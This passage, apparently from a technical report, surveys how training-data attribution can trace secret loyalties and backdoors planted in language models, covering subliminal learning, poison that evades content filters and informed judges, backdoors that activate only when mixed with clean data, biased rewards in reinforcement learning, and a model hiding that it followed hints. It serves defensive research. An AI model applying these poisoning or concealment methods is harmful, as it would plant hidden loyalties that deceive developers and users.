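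Student models can also pick up harmful traits, and from more realistic data. In one experiment, a teacher model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment, then trained a student on the remaining solutions. About 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

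No reader could have found the cause in the lists of numbers. Even the model did not pick up the preference when the researchers put the lists in its prompt instead of training it on them. *Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, reports a related result from pretraining. Their models learned secret responses to secret prompts from altered text that made up less than 0.005% of the training data. The data contained neither the prompts nor the responses, so a keyword search for a response would have found nothing.

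Cloud and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to think that gradients could identify poisoned examples that people reading the data would miss. They proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step toward some goal, then a student that takes a small step to imitate the teacher on any data will not move away from that goal, and will almost always move toward it. The proof relies on the dot product between the two models' parameter changes, which can't be negative. Influence scores also rely on dot products in parameter space, so they measure the right kind of quantity. But the theorem covers only a single small step, and each example's effect could be tiny.

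Subliminal learning generally works only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but less of one for an insider at a company that trains new models on the outputs of its earlier ones.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is also fragile. In their tests, it appeared when they trained a small adapter, but only at some adapter sizes, and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. An investigator should therefore collect responses for a query under the training system prompt, since the behavior may not appear otherwise.

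### Tracing a preference to lists of numbers

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, ran the most direct test of attribution on training data that doesn't show the behavior. They used lists of numbers to teach three models animal preferences, with three animals for each model. They then ranked the lists, and the tokens within them, by how much they influenced answers that named the animal.

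Rankings of whole lists were unreliable. EK-FAC worked well for a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, where the top 30% of the lists were enough to produce the full preference. It was much less useful when the same model's preference was for elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, no method ranked whole lists better than chance unless the animal was the dog. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

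EK-FAC did better on single tokens. The researchers trained one model on only the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens and another on only the lowest-scoring tenth. The difference between the two models' preferences was 0.25 to 1.30 times the effect of training on the full dataset, depending on the model and animal. One possible reason is that only a few tokens in each list carry the preference, so averaging over the list hides them. An investigator working with innocent-looking text should therefore keep each token's score, not just a total for each example.

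Gradient cosine similarity helped little, even after subtracting the average score for 16 other animals. Like subtracting a control principal, this subtraction can't recover a signal that the underlying method fails to detect.

The best method overall looked for divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Finding them requires other teachers for comparison, which an investigator might not have. The experiment also didn't test whether attribution can separate poisoned examples from clean ones, an important part of a real search. Every list came from a teacher with the preference, so the rankings only show which poisoned examples had the most effect.

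### Searching for a trait when nobody knows what it is

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares whole datasets instead of scoring examples. Its method, STIFLE, needs no query. An investigator who suspects a particular teacher collects several datasets it wrote for different tasks, trains a separate copy of the same base model on each, and records how the parameters change. The tasks teach different skills, so most of the change varies from one dataset to another. A trait the teacher passes on through everything it writes should change the parameters in nearly the same way each time.

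The method averages the parameter changes and then divides by how much they vary across datasets:

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here, Δ̄ is the average change, S is the table of variances and covariances across datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. Suppose three datasets move the model by 9, 3 and 3 along the direction for a skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the direction for the trait. The average change is 5 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so the skill dominates. The variances are 8 for the skill and about 0.0067 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

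Egan and colleagues used this to recover animal preferences that a teacher model had passed on through seven unrelated tasks. When they amplified the estimated direction in a model, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other subjects, so they could identify the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced the model's ability at the tasks.

If a loyalty is suspected, this method could identify the missing principal, which would let the investigator build a query in the usual way. It would also show that the loyalty was present across one source's data, but not which examples taught it. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to check what the direction does. It may also miss a loyalty that the teacher put into only some of its datasets, because it relies on consistency across them.

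### Poison that its makers cannot point to

Subliminal learning rarely works between different base models, but in *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned data from a Gemma model also affected GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2. Draganov and colleagues chose the attack with secret loyalties in mind. The training examples are short, ordinary answers to ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term. They filtered out every reference they could find to the person, country or religion that the model would come to favor.

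They then tried 11 defenses, some of which gave the defender far more information than a real one would have. For the strongest form of content inspection, they told a language model the target and how the attack worked, and gave it examples of what to look for. The table shows how much of the poison this model flagged, and how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favorite after training on the remaining data. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

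| Target | Poison flagged by the informed judge | Target named: random 10% removed | Target named: flagged examples removed | Target named: every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing weakened the effect, especially for Stalin, but most of it remained for the other targets. The preference therefore can't depend entirely on exact wording or come only from the few examples that hint at the target. In the follow-up post, the researchers write that even when they know the target, they can't identify anything in the data as the poison.

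The filters failed partly because of the setup. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so a filter that removed 6% of them left a dataset that was still entirely poison. If the poisoned fraction is what matters, no filter could have worked without removing nearly everything. The low detection rates are stronger evidence against content inspection, because the judge failed to recognize most of the poison even when given the answer.

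One of the failed defenses suggests that poison may be easier to recognize in groups of examples than in single ones. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on actual poison to sort examples into five categories, clean data and the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is nearly useless for judging one example, but over 500 examples from a single source, the gap would be more than five times the random error. However, a defender wouldn't normally have examples of the poison to train on, and the researchers used the classifier only to filter individual examples.

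As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of influence scores on this poison. The query would be easy to write, because the affected models readily name their favorite. But the effect may be spread over tens of thousands of examples, so the most promising test would compare the total influence of different sources. Even that test would not show how well attribution works on a loyalty, because a model that names the United Kingdom as its favorite country may not act on its behalf.

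### Examples that work only in combination

All of these methods assume that poison has some effect on its own. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poison that did almost nothing until they added clean data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but the prompts for them all mentioned the trigger, the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a model without the instruction, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

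The extra training steps don't explain the result, because training for just as long on the poison alone still had no effect. The same pattern appeared in three other experiments. All figures in the table are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Training data | Behavior measured | Poison alone | Poison mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
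| Outdated bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on how a task is graded | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can attribute the teacher's habit to either. It attributes it to the task, and the habit then stays out of ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. According to the regression, the share of the habit that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

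L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and a perfect match, 5,000 poisoned examples give 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

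This is a serious problem for a removal test, because removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones eliminates the German. An investigator who removed the clean lists first would correctly conclude that the behavior depended on them, and might then accuse whoever supplied them. Training on each set separately wouldn't help either, because neither teaches the behavior alone. Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing part of a training set in isolation can miss what that part does in the full mixture.

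Their experiments don't include attribution, but the formula can be used to calculate perfect influence scores. The influence of one more example is the slope of L, which is L²c/n_p² for a poisoned example and L²c/(a + n_c)² for a clean one when q is 1. With 100,000 clean lists, each poisoned list has 400 times the influence of a clean one, so a perfect ranking would put the poisoned lists first. With only 1,000 clean lists, L is 37% and each clean list has about 23 times the influence of a poisoned one, so even a perfect ranking would put the clean lists first.

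Adding up scores fails here too. For the larger mixture, the summed scores predict that removing all 100,000 clean lists would lower L by less than one percentage point, but L would fall by 73. Each clean list is almost redundant while the others remain, so a method based on small changes to the finished mixture can't detect that the whole set is essential. Heo and colleagues' correction uses the same estimate of how far the parameters move, so it would not solve this either.

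Replacing the suspected data should work better than removing it. The investigator keeps the prompts from one set, has a model known to be clean write new responses, and retrains on the full mixture. The German should disappear if the replaced set was the poisoned one, because the data no longer contains examples of the habit. If the replaced set was clean, the German should remain, because the new lists provide the same contrast as the old ones. Clarke and colleagues did not run this test, but they used the original model to write their clean lists in the same way.

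Even a successful replacement test would not prove that anyone planned the combination. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If one of the specialized models had an unintended habit, the new model could learn it as a backdoor that nobody designed, with that model's specialty acting as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the clean data.

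## Loyalties taught by reinforcement learning or across several training stages

Removing or replacing suspected examples requires a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning doesn't have one, because the model writes its own responses during training and a reward determines which of them it learns from. An attacker who controls the reward doesn't need to write any training text. The source of the loyalty may be a rule in a grading program, a language model used as the grader, or an annotator's label on a pair of responses.

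### Finding a faulty reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real search for the source of a behavior that was trained in by accident. Users had noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. A personality option called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the researchers looked at how they had trained that option. They compared responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned the creatures with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

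This search used no influence scores, and a developer could run it for a suspected loyalty. The developer would compare how each grader scores logged responses that favor the principal and responses to the same tasks that don't, then repeat the comparison for control principals. This requires no retraining, but it would miss a grader whose bias appears only in situations absent from the log.

The goblin habit also spread beyond the training that had rewarded it. Mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion when the Nerdy option was off as when it was on. OpenAI later found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the option. It describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's own responses as fine-tuning examples. An attribution method could correctly rank such examples first, but a model would have written them, and the original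 cause would be a reward in an earlier model's training.

### From a preference label to the final model

Preference labels often reach the final model through an intermediate one. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If r⁺ and r⁻ are its scores for the accepted and rejected responses, the probability it gives to the label is p = 1/(1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻)). Its loss on the pair is −ln p, and the gradient of that loss is

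−(1 − p)(∇r⁺ − ∇r⁻)

Each pair therefore pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the reward model scores an even-handed response two points above one that favors the principal. A correct label on this pair has p = 0.88 and a strength of 0.12. A false label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.88, more than seven times as much. Once the reward model has learned the bias, the false labels fit well and their gradients shrink, so the low-loss penalty applies here too. An investigator should also score the pairs on early checkpoints of the reward model for this reason.

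Reinforcement learning then passes the reward model's bias to the language model, though the language model never trains on the pair itself. A small bias in the reward model can become a large one in the final model. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reached its optimum, raising the score gap between two responses by Δ would multiply the odds of the favored one by e^(Δ/β). With β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the factor is 148, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 7. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and it can't reinforce a disloyal response until the model happens to write one.

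Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted influence functions to each step of this process. They trained four language models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 preference pairs. They used the ordinary prediction loss on the accepted response for supervised fine-tuning, and the DPO loss on the pair for DPO, which has no separate reward model. For the reinforcement learning step, they concluded that they could not measure a pair's influence on the language model directly, so they measured its influence on the reward model instead. Their queries were pairs of responses that the language model wrote before and after the step being studied.

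This substitute estimates whether a preference pair taught the reward model to favor the new behavior, but not how much of that preference reinforcement learning passed on. To estimate that as well, an investigator could work out roughly how much each pair changed the reward for every response in the training log, then multiply each change by that response's influence on the final behavior. Errors in the two estimates would compound. Li and colleagues checked their scores against overall trends in the models' behavior and against intuition about a few examples, which is weaker evidence than a removal test.

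The first half of the route has been tested better. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model with eight billion parameters on 15,000 pairs after reversing some of the labels. One version reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses, and another reversed 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. Influence scores identified the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while methods that looked for outliers or for pairs the model was unsure of reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did by reading the pairs.

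The query was a set of correctly labeled pairs chosen to expose the bias, such as pairs in which the better response was also short. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62. To trace a loyalty, the investigator could use pairs that match the style of the training data and whose accepted response treats the principal even-handedly.

An AUC of 0.80 would not help an investigator much if the poison fraction were small. *SAFER* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which altering 0.5% of the preference data or less was enough to change a model's behavior. That is 75 pairs in a dataset of 15,000. If the scores of poisoned and clean pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an investigator would have to read about 1,800 pairs to find half of the 75. Adding up the scores by annotator would probably work better.

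Honest labeling mistakes also make an attacker's changes harder to identify. When Min and colleagues applied their length query to the original labels, which nobody had tampered with, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

### Tracing a behavior to single responses

The closest test of attribution on reinforcement learning itself is BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments and controls from *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. Amit Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer one nonsense word with another. Brief supervised fine-tuning introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a hidden bonus, early in training, to some responses that contained the second word.

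In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal confirmed the cause by retraining without the boosted responses on three random seeds. This lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference. On one seed, the rate was still about 65% afterward because the supervised examples had already taught part of the behavior.

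He then tested whether gradient methods could find the boosted responses in the main setup. The table compares these methods with a control that ranks responses by gradient size alone, without a query. If N responses were boosted, precision is the share of the N highest-ranked responses that were boosted.

| Test | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training steps: precision of the best method with a query | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
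| Whole training steps: precision of gradient size alone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Whole training steps: precision expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Single responses: AUC of gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Single responses: AUC of gradient size alone | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Planted word only: cosine with a query from real responses | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Planted word only: cosine with an artificial query | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

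The precision of 0.40 is well above the 0.09 expected by chance, but gradient size alone did about as well. This is because of the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to each prompt, and GRPO computes a weight for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all earn a reward of 1, their weights are all zero, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a bonus raises one reward to 9, that response gets a weight of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Raising it only to 2 would give the same weights. The hidden bonus therefore creates large gradients wherever it breaks a tie, whatever behavior it rewards.

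The whole-step test also gave every response in a step the same gradient, so no method could separate a boosted response from the others in the same step. Among the early steps that had changed the model, every method, including a random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance. The methods had detected when the model was learning but had not identified which responses taught it the behavior.

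Scoring each response separately avoids this problem but introduces another. At the checkpoint Nautiyal studied, 82 to 93% of the responses already contained the planted word. Responses without it had a low probability, so ranking by average token probability could separate the two kinds without using gradients. On seed 2 this ranking had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for gradient direction. The table shows the AUCs after he corrected for this, and no method is consistently best. With new responses from the same seed 1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

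The only signal that held on all three seeds was that the planted word's gradient pointed in a similar direction to a query built from the word's appearances in real responses. In a whole response, the gradients of the other words probably obscure this signal. A loyalty may not have a telltale word, so the result might not apply to loyalties, but it is another reason to keep separate scores for each token.

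The last row of the table matters when the model won't produce a disloyal response and an auditor has to write one. Nautiyal's artificial query put the planted word at the start of a reply, where the model didn't normally use it, and the match vanished or reversed. The auditor should therefore put the disloyal act where it would naturally come in one of the model's own responses.

Nautiyal proposes a checklist for anyone who tests attribution on reinforcement learning:

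- Compare every method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Work out in advance how far above chance a perfect method could score.
- Check that the stored gradients cover the parameters involved in the behavior. (An early version of his own code left out the planted words entirely.)
- Build the query from places where the behavior really occurs.
- Compare the ranking with one based on token probability.
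- Repeat the test with several random seeds and several fresh sets of responses.

These experiments are too small to show that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally. They used one small model and one planted word, which a keyword search would have found at once. The training logs didn't include the text of the responses, so the single-response tests used newly generated responses. But the controls apply to any study, and a positive result is hard to trust without them.

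### Following a response through later rounds

Reinforcement learning alternates between collecting a model's responses and updating the model on them, so early responses affect which responses it later learns from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this circularity by scoring one round at a time. Within a round the responses are fixed, so a TracIn-style dot product can estimate how each one contributed to that round's update. The query can be the log-probability of a particular action, such as a single disloyal response, or an estimate of the model's overall performance.

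Under the overall query, the most harmful records were often ones where the algorithm had wrongly estimated how good an action was. In simulated games and control tasks, dropping the records scored as harmful reduced the number of rounds needed to match normal training by 20 to 67%. It also sped up training that made a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic.

But an investigator has to choose the right round. Hu and colleagues followed a simulated driver as it learned to slow down behind other cars. At first, the top-ranked records were mostly ones in which the driver was rewarded for slowing down in any situation. Later, they came from situations similar to the one in the query, and by the end most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. Rounds in which a behavior is still growing are therefore more informative than the last ones. In Nautiyal's experiments, a version of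 this method limited to late responses found none of the boosted ones, because they were all early.

A score for one round can also differ from the long-term effect. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a small change in the parameters, Δ, through every later update:

new Δ = (I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀

Here, I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian and Δ₀ is the change at the start of the current round. The first term describes how later training weakens or strengthens the change. In the four-number example, this term is the factor of 0.9 that made each push fade. The term BΔ₀ describes how the changed model's responses would differ. In a simulated moon landing, some actions looked harmful in the round when they occurred but improved the final result.

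On two simulated robots, these scores correlated with the results of retraining at 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These correlations are still low, even though the test covered only two rounds. Leaving out BΔ₀ made almost no difference.

The effect of early responses on later ones could matter more for a loyalty, which starts out rare. Suppose a biased grader rewards one disloyal response in a thousand, and this raises the rate to two in a thousand. The next round then contains twice as many disloyal responses for the grader to reward. Much of the eventual loyalty would depend on that first response, and a method that treated the later responses as fixed would miss this. Liu and colleagues say they don't know when such effects become dominant.

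This feedback also affects the removal test. If the developer deletes the rewarded responses but keeps the biased grader, the model may write new ones and learn the loyalty again. It is better to replace the grader and repeat the training several times. Three runs in Nautiyal's main experiment, identical except for the random seed, ended with the planted behavior in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses, so a single run without the behavior would be weak evidence.

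### When poison shows only after a later stage

A loyalty may first become visible in a training stage that didn't teach it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that behavior planted in pretraining can stay mostly hidden until clean fine-tuning, then persist through the later stages.

Published checkpoints help show when a behavior appears. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) used OLMo 3's checkpoints to study how the model follows hints about the answer to a question. The model mostly learned to follow hints in supervised fine-tuning, but it became more likely to hide that it had followed them during DPO. A loyalty and its concealment could likewise come from different stages. The strength of a behavior at each checkpoint is a poor guide to its source, because *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that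 habits learned in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning grew or shrank unpredictably in later stages, though they generally didn't disappear.

Checkpoints from a single training run aren't enough to separate what the model learned in one stage from what it carried over from earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five training sequences built from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, with stages left out or reordered. A developer who suspects a loyalty could train four versions of the stage in which it appeared, pairing both a suspect and a clean starting model with both suspect and clean data.

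| Starting model | Clean data in this stage | Suspected data in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Should show no loyalty | Tests whether this stage's data alone is enough |
| Suspected | Tests whether an earlier stage alone is enough | Repeats the original training, so should show the loyalty |

If the clean model becomes loyal after training on the suspected data, this stage was enough to teach the loyalty. If the suspected model is loyal even after training on clean data, an earlier stage was enough. If the loyalty appears only when the suspected model is trained on the suspected data, both stages were needed, and neither dataset would appear responsible if tested alone.

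A less demanding test might narrow the choice first. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that the parameter change between two checkpoints reflects how strongly fine-tuning pushed the model toward harmful behavior. The ordering by strength stayed almost the same when the learning rate, training time and adapter settings changed. To test for a loyalty this way, the developer would need a comparable reference for favoring the suspected principal, since a general measure of harm might not detect it.

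### Which checkpoint to score

An ordinary influence function takes both gradients on the finished model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this fails for data from an earlier stage because the calculation assumes the final parameters are still the best fit to that data. Later training may have made the model forget some of it.

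It makes more sense to take the query's gradient on a model that shows the loyalty, and each example's gradient on a checkpoint from the time when the model was learning from that example. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, developed a way to connect the two, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended it to language models whose fine-tuning updates every parameter. They treat fine-tuning as if it included a penalty, with weight α, for moving away from the pretrained model. If θ₁ and H₁ are the parameters and Hessian after pretraining, and θ₂ and H₂ are those after fine-tuning, the influence of a pretraining example z is

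−α ∇f(θ₂)ᵀ (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁)

(Their version leaves out the constant −α.) From right to left in the formula, the example moves the pretrained model, fine-tuning passes on part of that movement, and that part changes the query. In a direction where the fine-tuning data has curvature h, the share that survives is α/(h + α). With α = 1, that is 10% where h is 9 and 100% where h is 0. Clean fine-tuning data unrelated to the principal may have almost no curvature in the directions that matter, so nearly all of the poison's effect would survive.

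Bao and colleagues tested the method on a 560-million-parameter model by searching for the sentences behind facts it had learned. With light damping, the method did better than using the finished model alone, though it was still far from perfect. Heavy damping removed most of that advantage. In another test, a model wrongly said that fortune cookies came from China. The top-ranked article described a similar cookie from Japan, which was the right subject but contradicted the answer. To save time, their search also considered only documents similar in meaning to the query, which would exclude poisoned documents that look innocent.

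SOURCE, the method that divides training into segments, can treat each stage as its own segment. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments, so a developer would not have to keep every intermediate model. But in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Hoogland (2025) found that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a model moves from one phase of learning to the next. A developer who relied on a single checkpoint could therefore mistake a poisoned example for one that opposed the loyalty.

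Scores from different training stages shouldn't be ranked together, even if they are good within each stage. A pretraining score may measure how a whole document affects prediction loss, while a preference score may measure how a preference pair affects a reward model, and a reinforcement learning score may measure the effect of one response, weighted by its reward. Learning rates, damping and the number of passes through the data also differ between stages. Li and colleagues divided each score by the largest one in the same step, so a score of 0.5 means half the strongest influence in that step, and the scores don't show which step mattered more.

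An investigator should therefore rank examples within each stage, then compare stages using a measure that applies to all of them, such as the predicted drop in the final model's disloyal responses if a given batch were left out of training. MAGIC and SOURCE can estimate this in principle, but no published test shows that they can do so from pretraining through reinforcement learning. For now, it is more reliable to retrain the model with one stage's data or rewards replaced and compare the results.

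## What attribution costs on the largest models

A developer can afford only a few retraining runs on a large model, so it has to use influence scores first to narrow the search for the poisoned data. Computing these scores for post-training data takes little enough compute to be practical, but for pretraining data it can take nearly as much as training the model did.

### Where the money goes

The investigator has to compute a gradient for every training example, store it, estimate the curvature of the loss, and compare the stored gradients with each query. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the resources each of these steps took on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They searched the 3.8 million examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning, cut to at most 512 tokens each, and computed the gradients on two H200 graphics processors (GPUs). The table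 shows two settings, which differ in how much detail they keep from each gradient.

| Cost | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the gradients | 185 hours | 195 hours |
| Storing them | 358 GB | 1,433 GB |
| Estimating curvature | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Answering 1,000 queries | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

Computing the gradients takes nearly all the time. It takes about as much computation as training on the same data once, because both run a forward pass, which predicts the text, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Attribution keeps the gradients separate instead of averaging them over each batch as training does.

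This search covered at most 1.9 billion tokens and took 370 GPU-hours in the setting that used less compute. A pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens would be about 7,700 times as large, so searching it at the same rate would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, or four months on 1,000 GPUs. Developers usually train on most pretraining text only once or a few times, so one more pass would take a large fraction of the original training compute. They could use a similar amount of compute to retrain the model without one suspected source, but the gradient pass covers every source at once.

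### Storing gradients or computing them again

An uncompressed gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at two bytes per number, and 3.8 million such gradients would take 532 million GB.

One way around this is to prepare the queries first, then compute each training gradient, compare it with all the queries, and keep only the scores. Bergson, the open-source library from Quirke and colleagues, can do this for a training set of any size without compressing the gradients. But every new batch of queries needs another pass through the data. On GPT-2, Li and colleagues needed 20 hours to answer 487 queries with EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients, and less than five minutes with methods that had already stored them.

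An investigator tracing a loyalty will probably need more than one batch of queries. A single pass could handle 25 possible principals in ten situations each, but if the investigator then found a new name or situation in the top-ranked documents, testing it would require another full pass. With stored gradients, these follow-up queries take little compute.

### How LoGra and LoRIF compress a gradient

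*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, a compression method meant to help credit or pay the people whose data trained a model. It relies on the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens:

G = Σ d xᵀ

Here, x is the list of signals entering the matrix, and d is the list of gradients with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC also uses these two lists. If each has 4,096 numbers, G has about 16.8 million.

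LoGra shortens the lists before multiplying them. It multiplies x by a fixed random matrix B and d by another, A, which might leave 32 numbers in each. It then multiplies the short lists together and adds up the results:

G̃ = Σ (A d)(B x)ᵀ = A G Bᵀ

The result is a 32 × 32 table of 1,024 numbers. The investigator would get the same table by computing the full gradient and then shrinking it, but the computer never has to build the full gradient.

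(The library from Liu and colleagues can also keep the lists without multiplying them. For a matrix of this size, that takes less space than the full gradient if the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens, though far more than LoGra's table.)

LoRIF compresses LoGra's table further by approximating it as one column of numbers times one row:

G̃ ≈ u vᵀ

LoRIF represents each 32 × 32 gradient table by one column and one row, which takes 32 + 32 = 64 numbers instead of 1,024. To compare two gradients, it multiplies the dot product of their columns by the dot product of their rows, without rebuilding either table.

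The approximation works better the more a single pattern dominates the gradient. On Apertus-70B, one column and one row captured 74% of the squared size of the gradient in the attention layers and 55% in the other layers. On GPT-2 and OLMo 3 7B, they captured only 30 to 39%. LoRIF can make up for some of this loss by starting from a larger LoGra table, since a table with four times as many numbers only doubles the length of the column and row.

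Curvature also becomes expensive with larger tables. LoGra's curvature estimate for a weight matrix has a row and a column for every number in the compressed gradient. If a compressed gradient has about 150,000 numbers, the estimate takes over 80 GB for a single matrix, even in GPT-2. LoRIF measures the curvature only in the r directions where the training gradients are strongest, and uses the damping constant λ everywhere else. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the components of the training and query gradients in direction i, and sᵢ is the curvature there, the score is

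Σ aᵢbᵢ / (sᵢ + λ) + (the rest of the dot product) / λ

where the sum runs over the r measured directions. For Apertus-70B, r was 512 for each matrix.

Reddy and colleagues used a simpler version to score Tulu 3's 939,343 examples in about an hour. They dropped the curvature term, kept 64 numbers per weight matrix, and used only the last four of the similar blocks that make up the network. Each block has seven weight matrices, so they stored 4 × 7 × 64 = 1,792 numbers per example, or 3.6 kB at two bytes per number. The next table compares this with the full gradient and with the storage per example that Li and colleagues needed for Apertus-70B.

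| What the investigator stores | One example | 939,343 examples | Ten billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 132,000 TB | 1.4 billion TB |
| LoRIF, more detail | 377 kB | 354 GB | 3,770 TB |
| LoRIF, less detail | 94 kB | 89 GB | 943 TB |
| Simplified version, last four blocks | 3.6 kB | 3.4 GB | 36 TB |

Searching even ten billion documents would then be manageable. Li and colleagues' system read 358 GB and answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes. At that rate, it would read 36 TB in about six hours. The obstacle at pretraining scale is computing the gradients before the search.

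### How much accuracy compression loses

GPT-2 is small enough to retrain many times, so Li and colleagues could check the scores against the effects of removing data. Accuracy in the table is the linear datamodeling score.

| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 2 GB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF, large | 549 GB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
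| LoGra | 617 GB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, medium | 18 GB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, small | 4 GB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |
| LoGra's gradients without curvature | 617 GB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |

Heavy compression more than halves LoRIF's accuracy, and leaving out curvature reduces LoGra's even more. Reddy and colleagues justified leaving it out by saying they only needed to rank the examples, but that argument is weak because curvature changes the order of the scores as well as their size. Their filtered dataset did make models harder to attack, so crude scores can be good enough for choosing a fifth of a dataset to discard, but finding a few hundred poisoned examples among a million is much harder.

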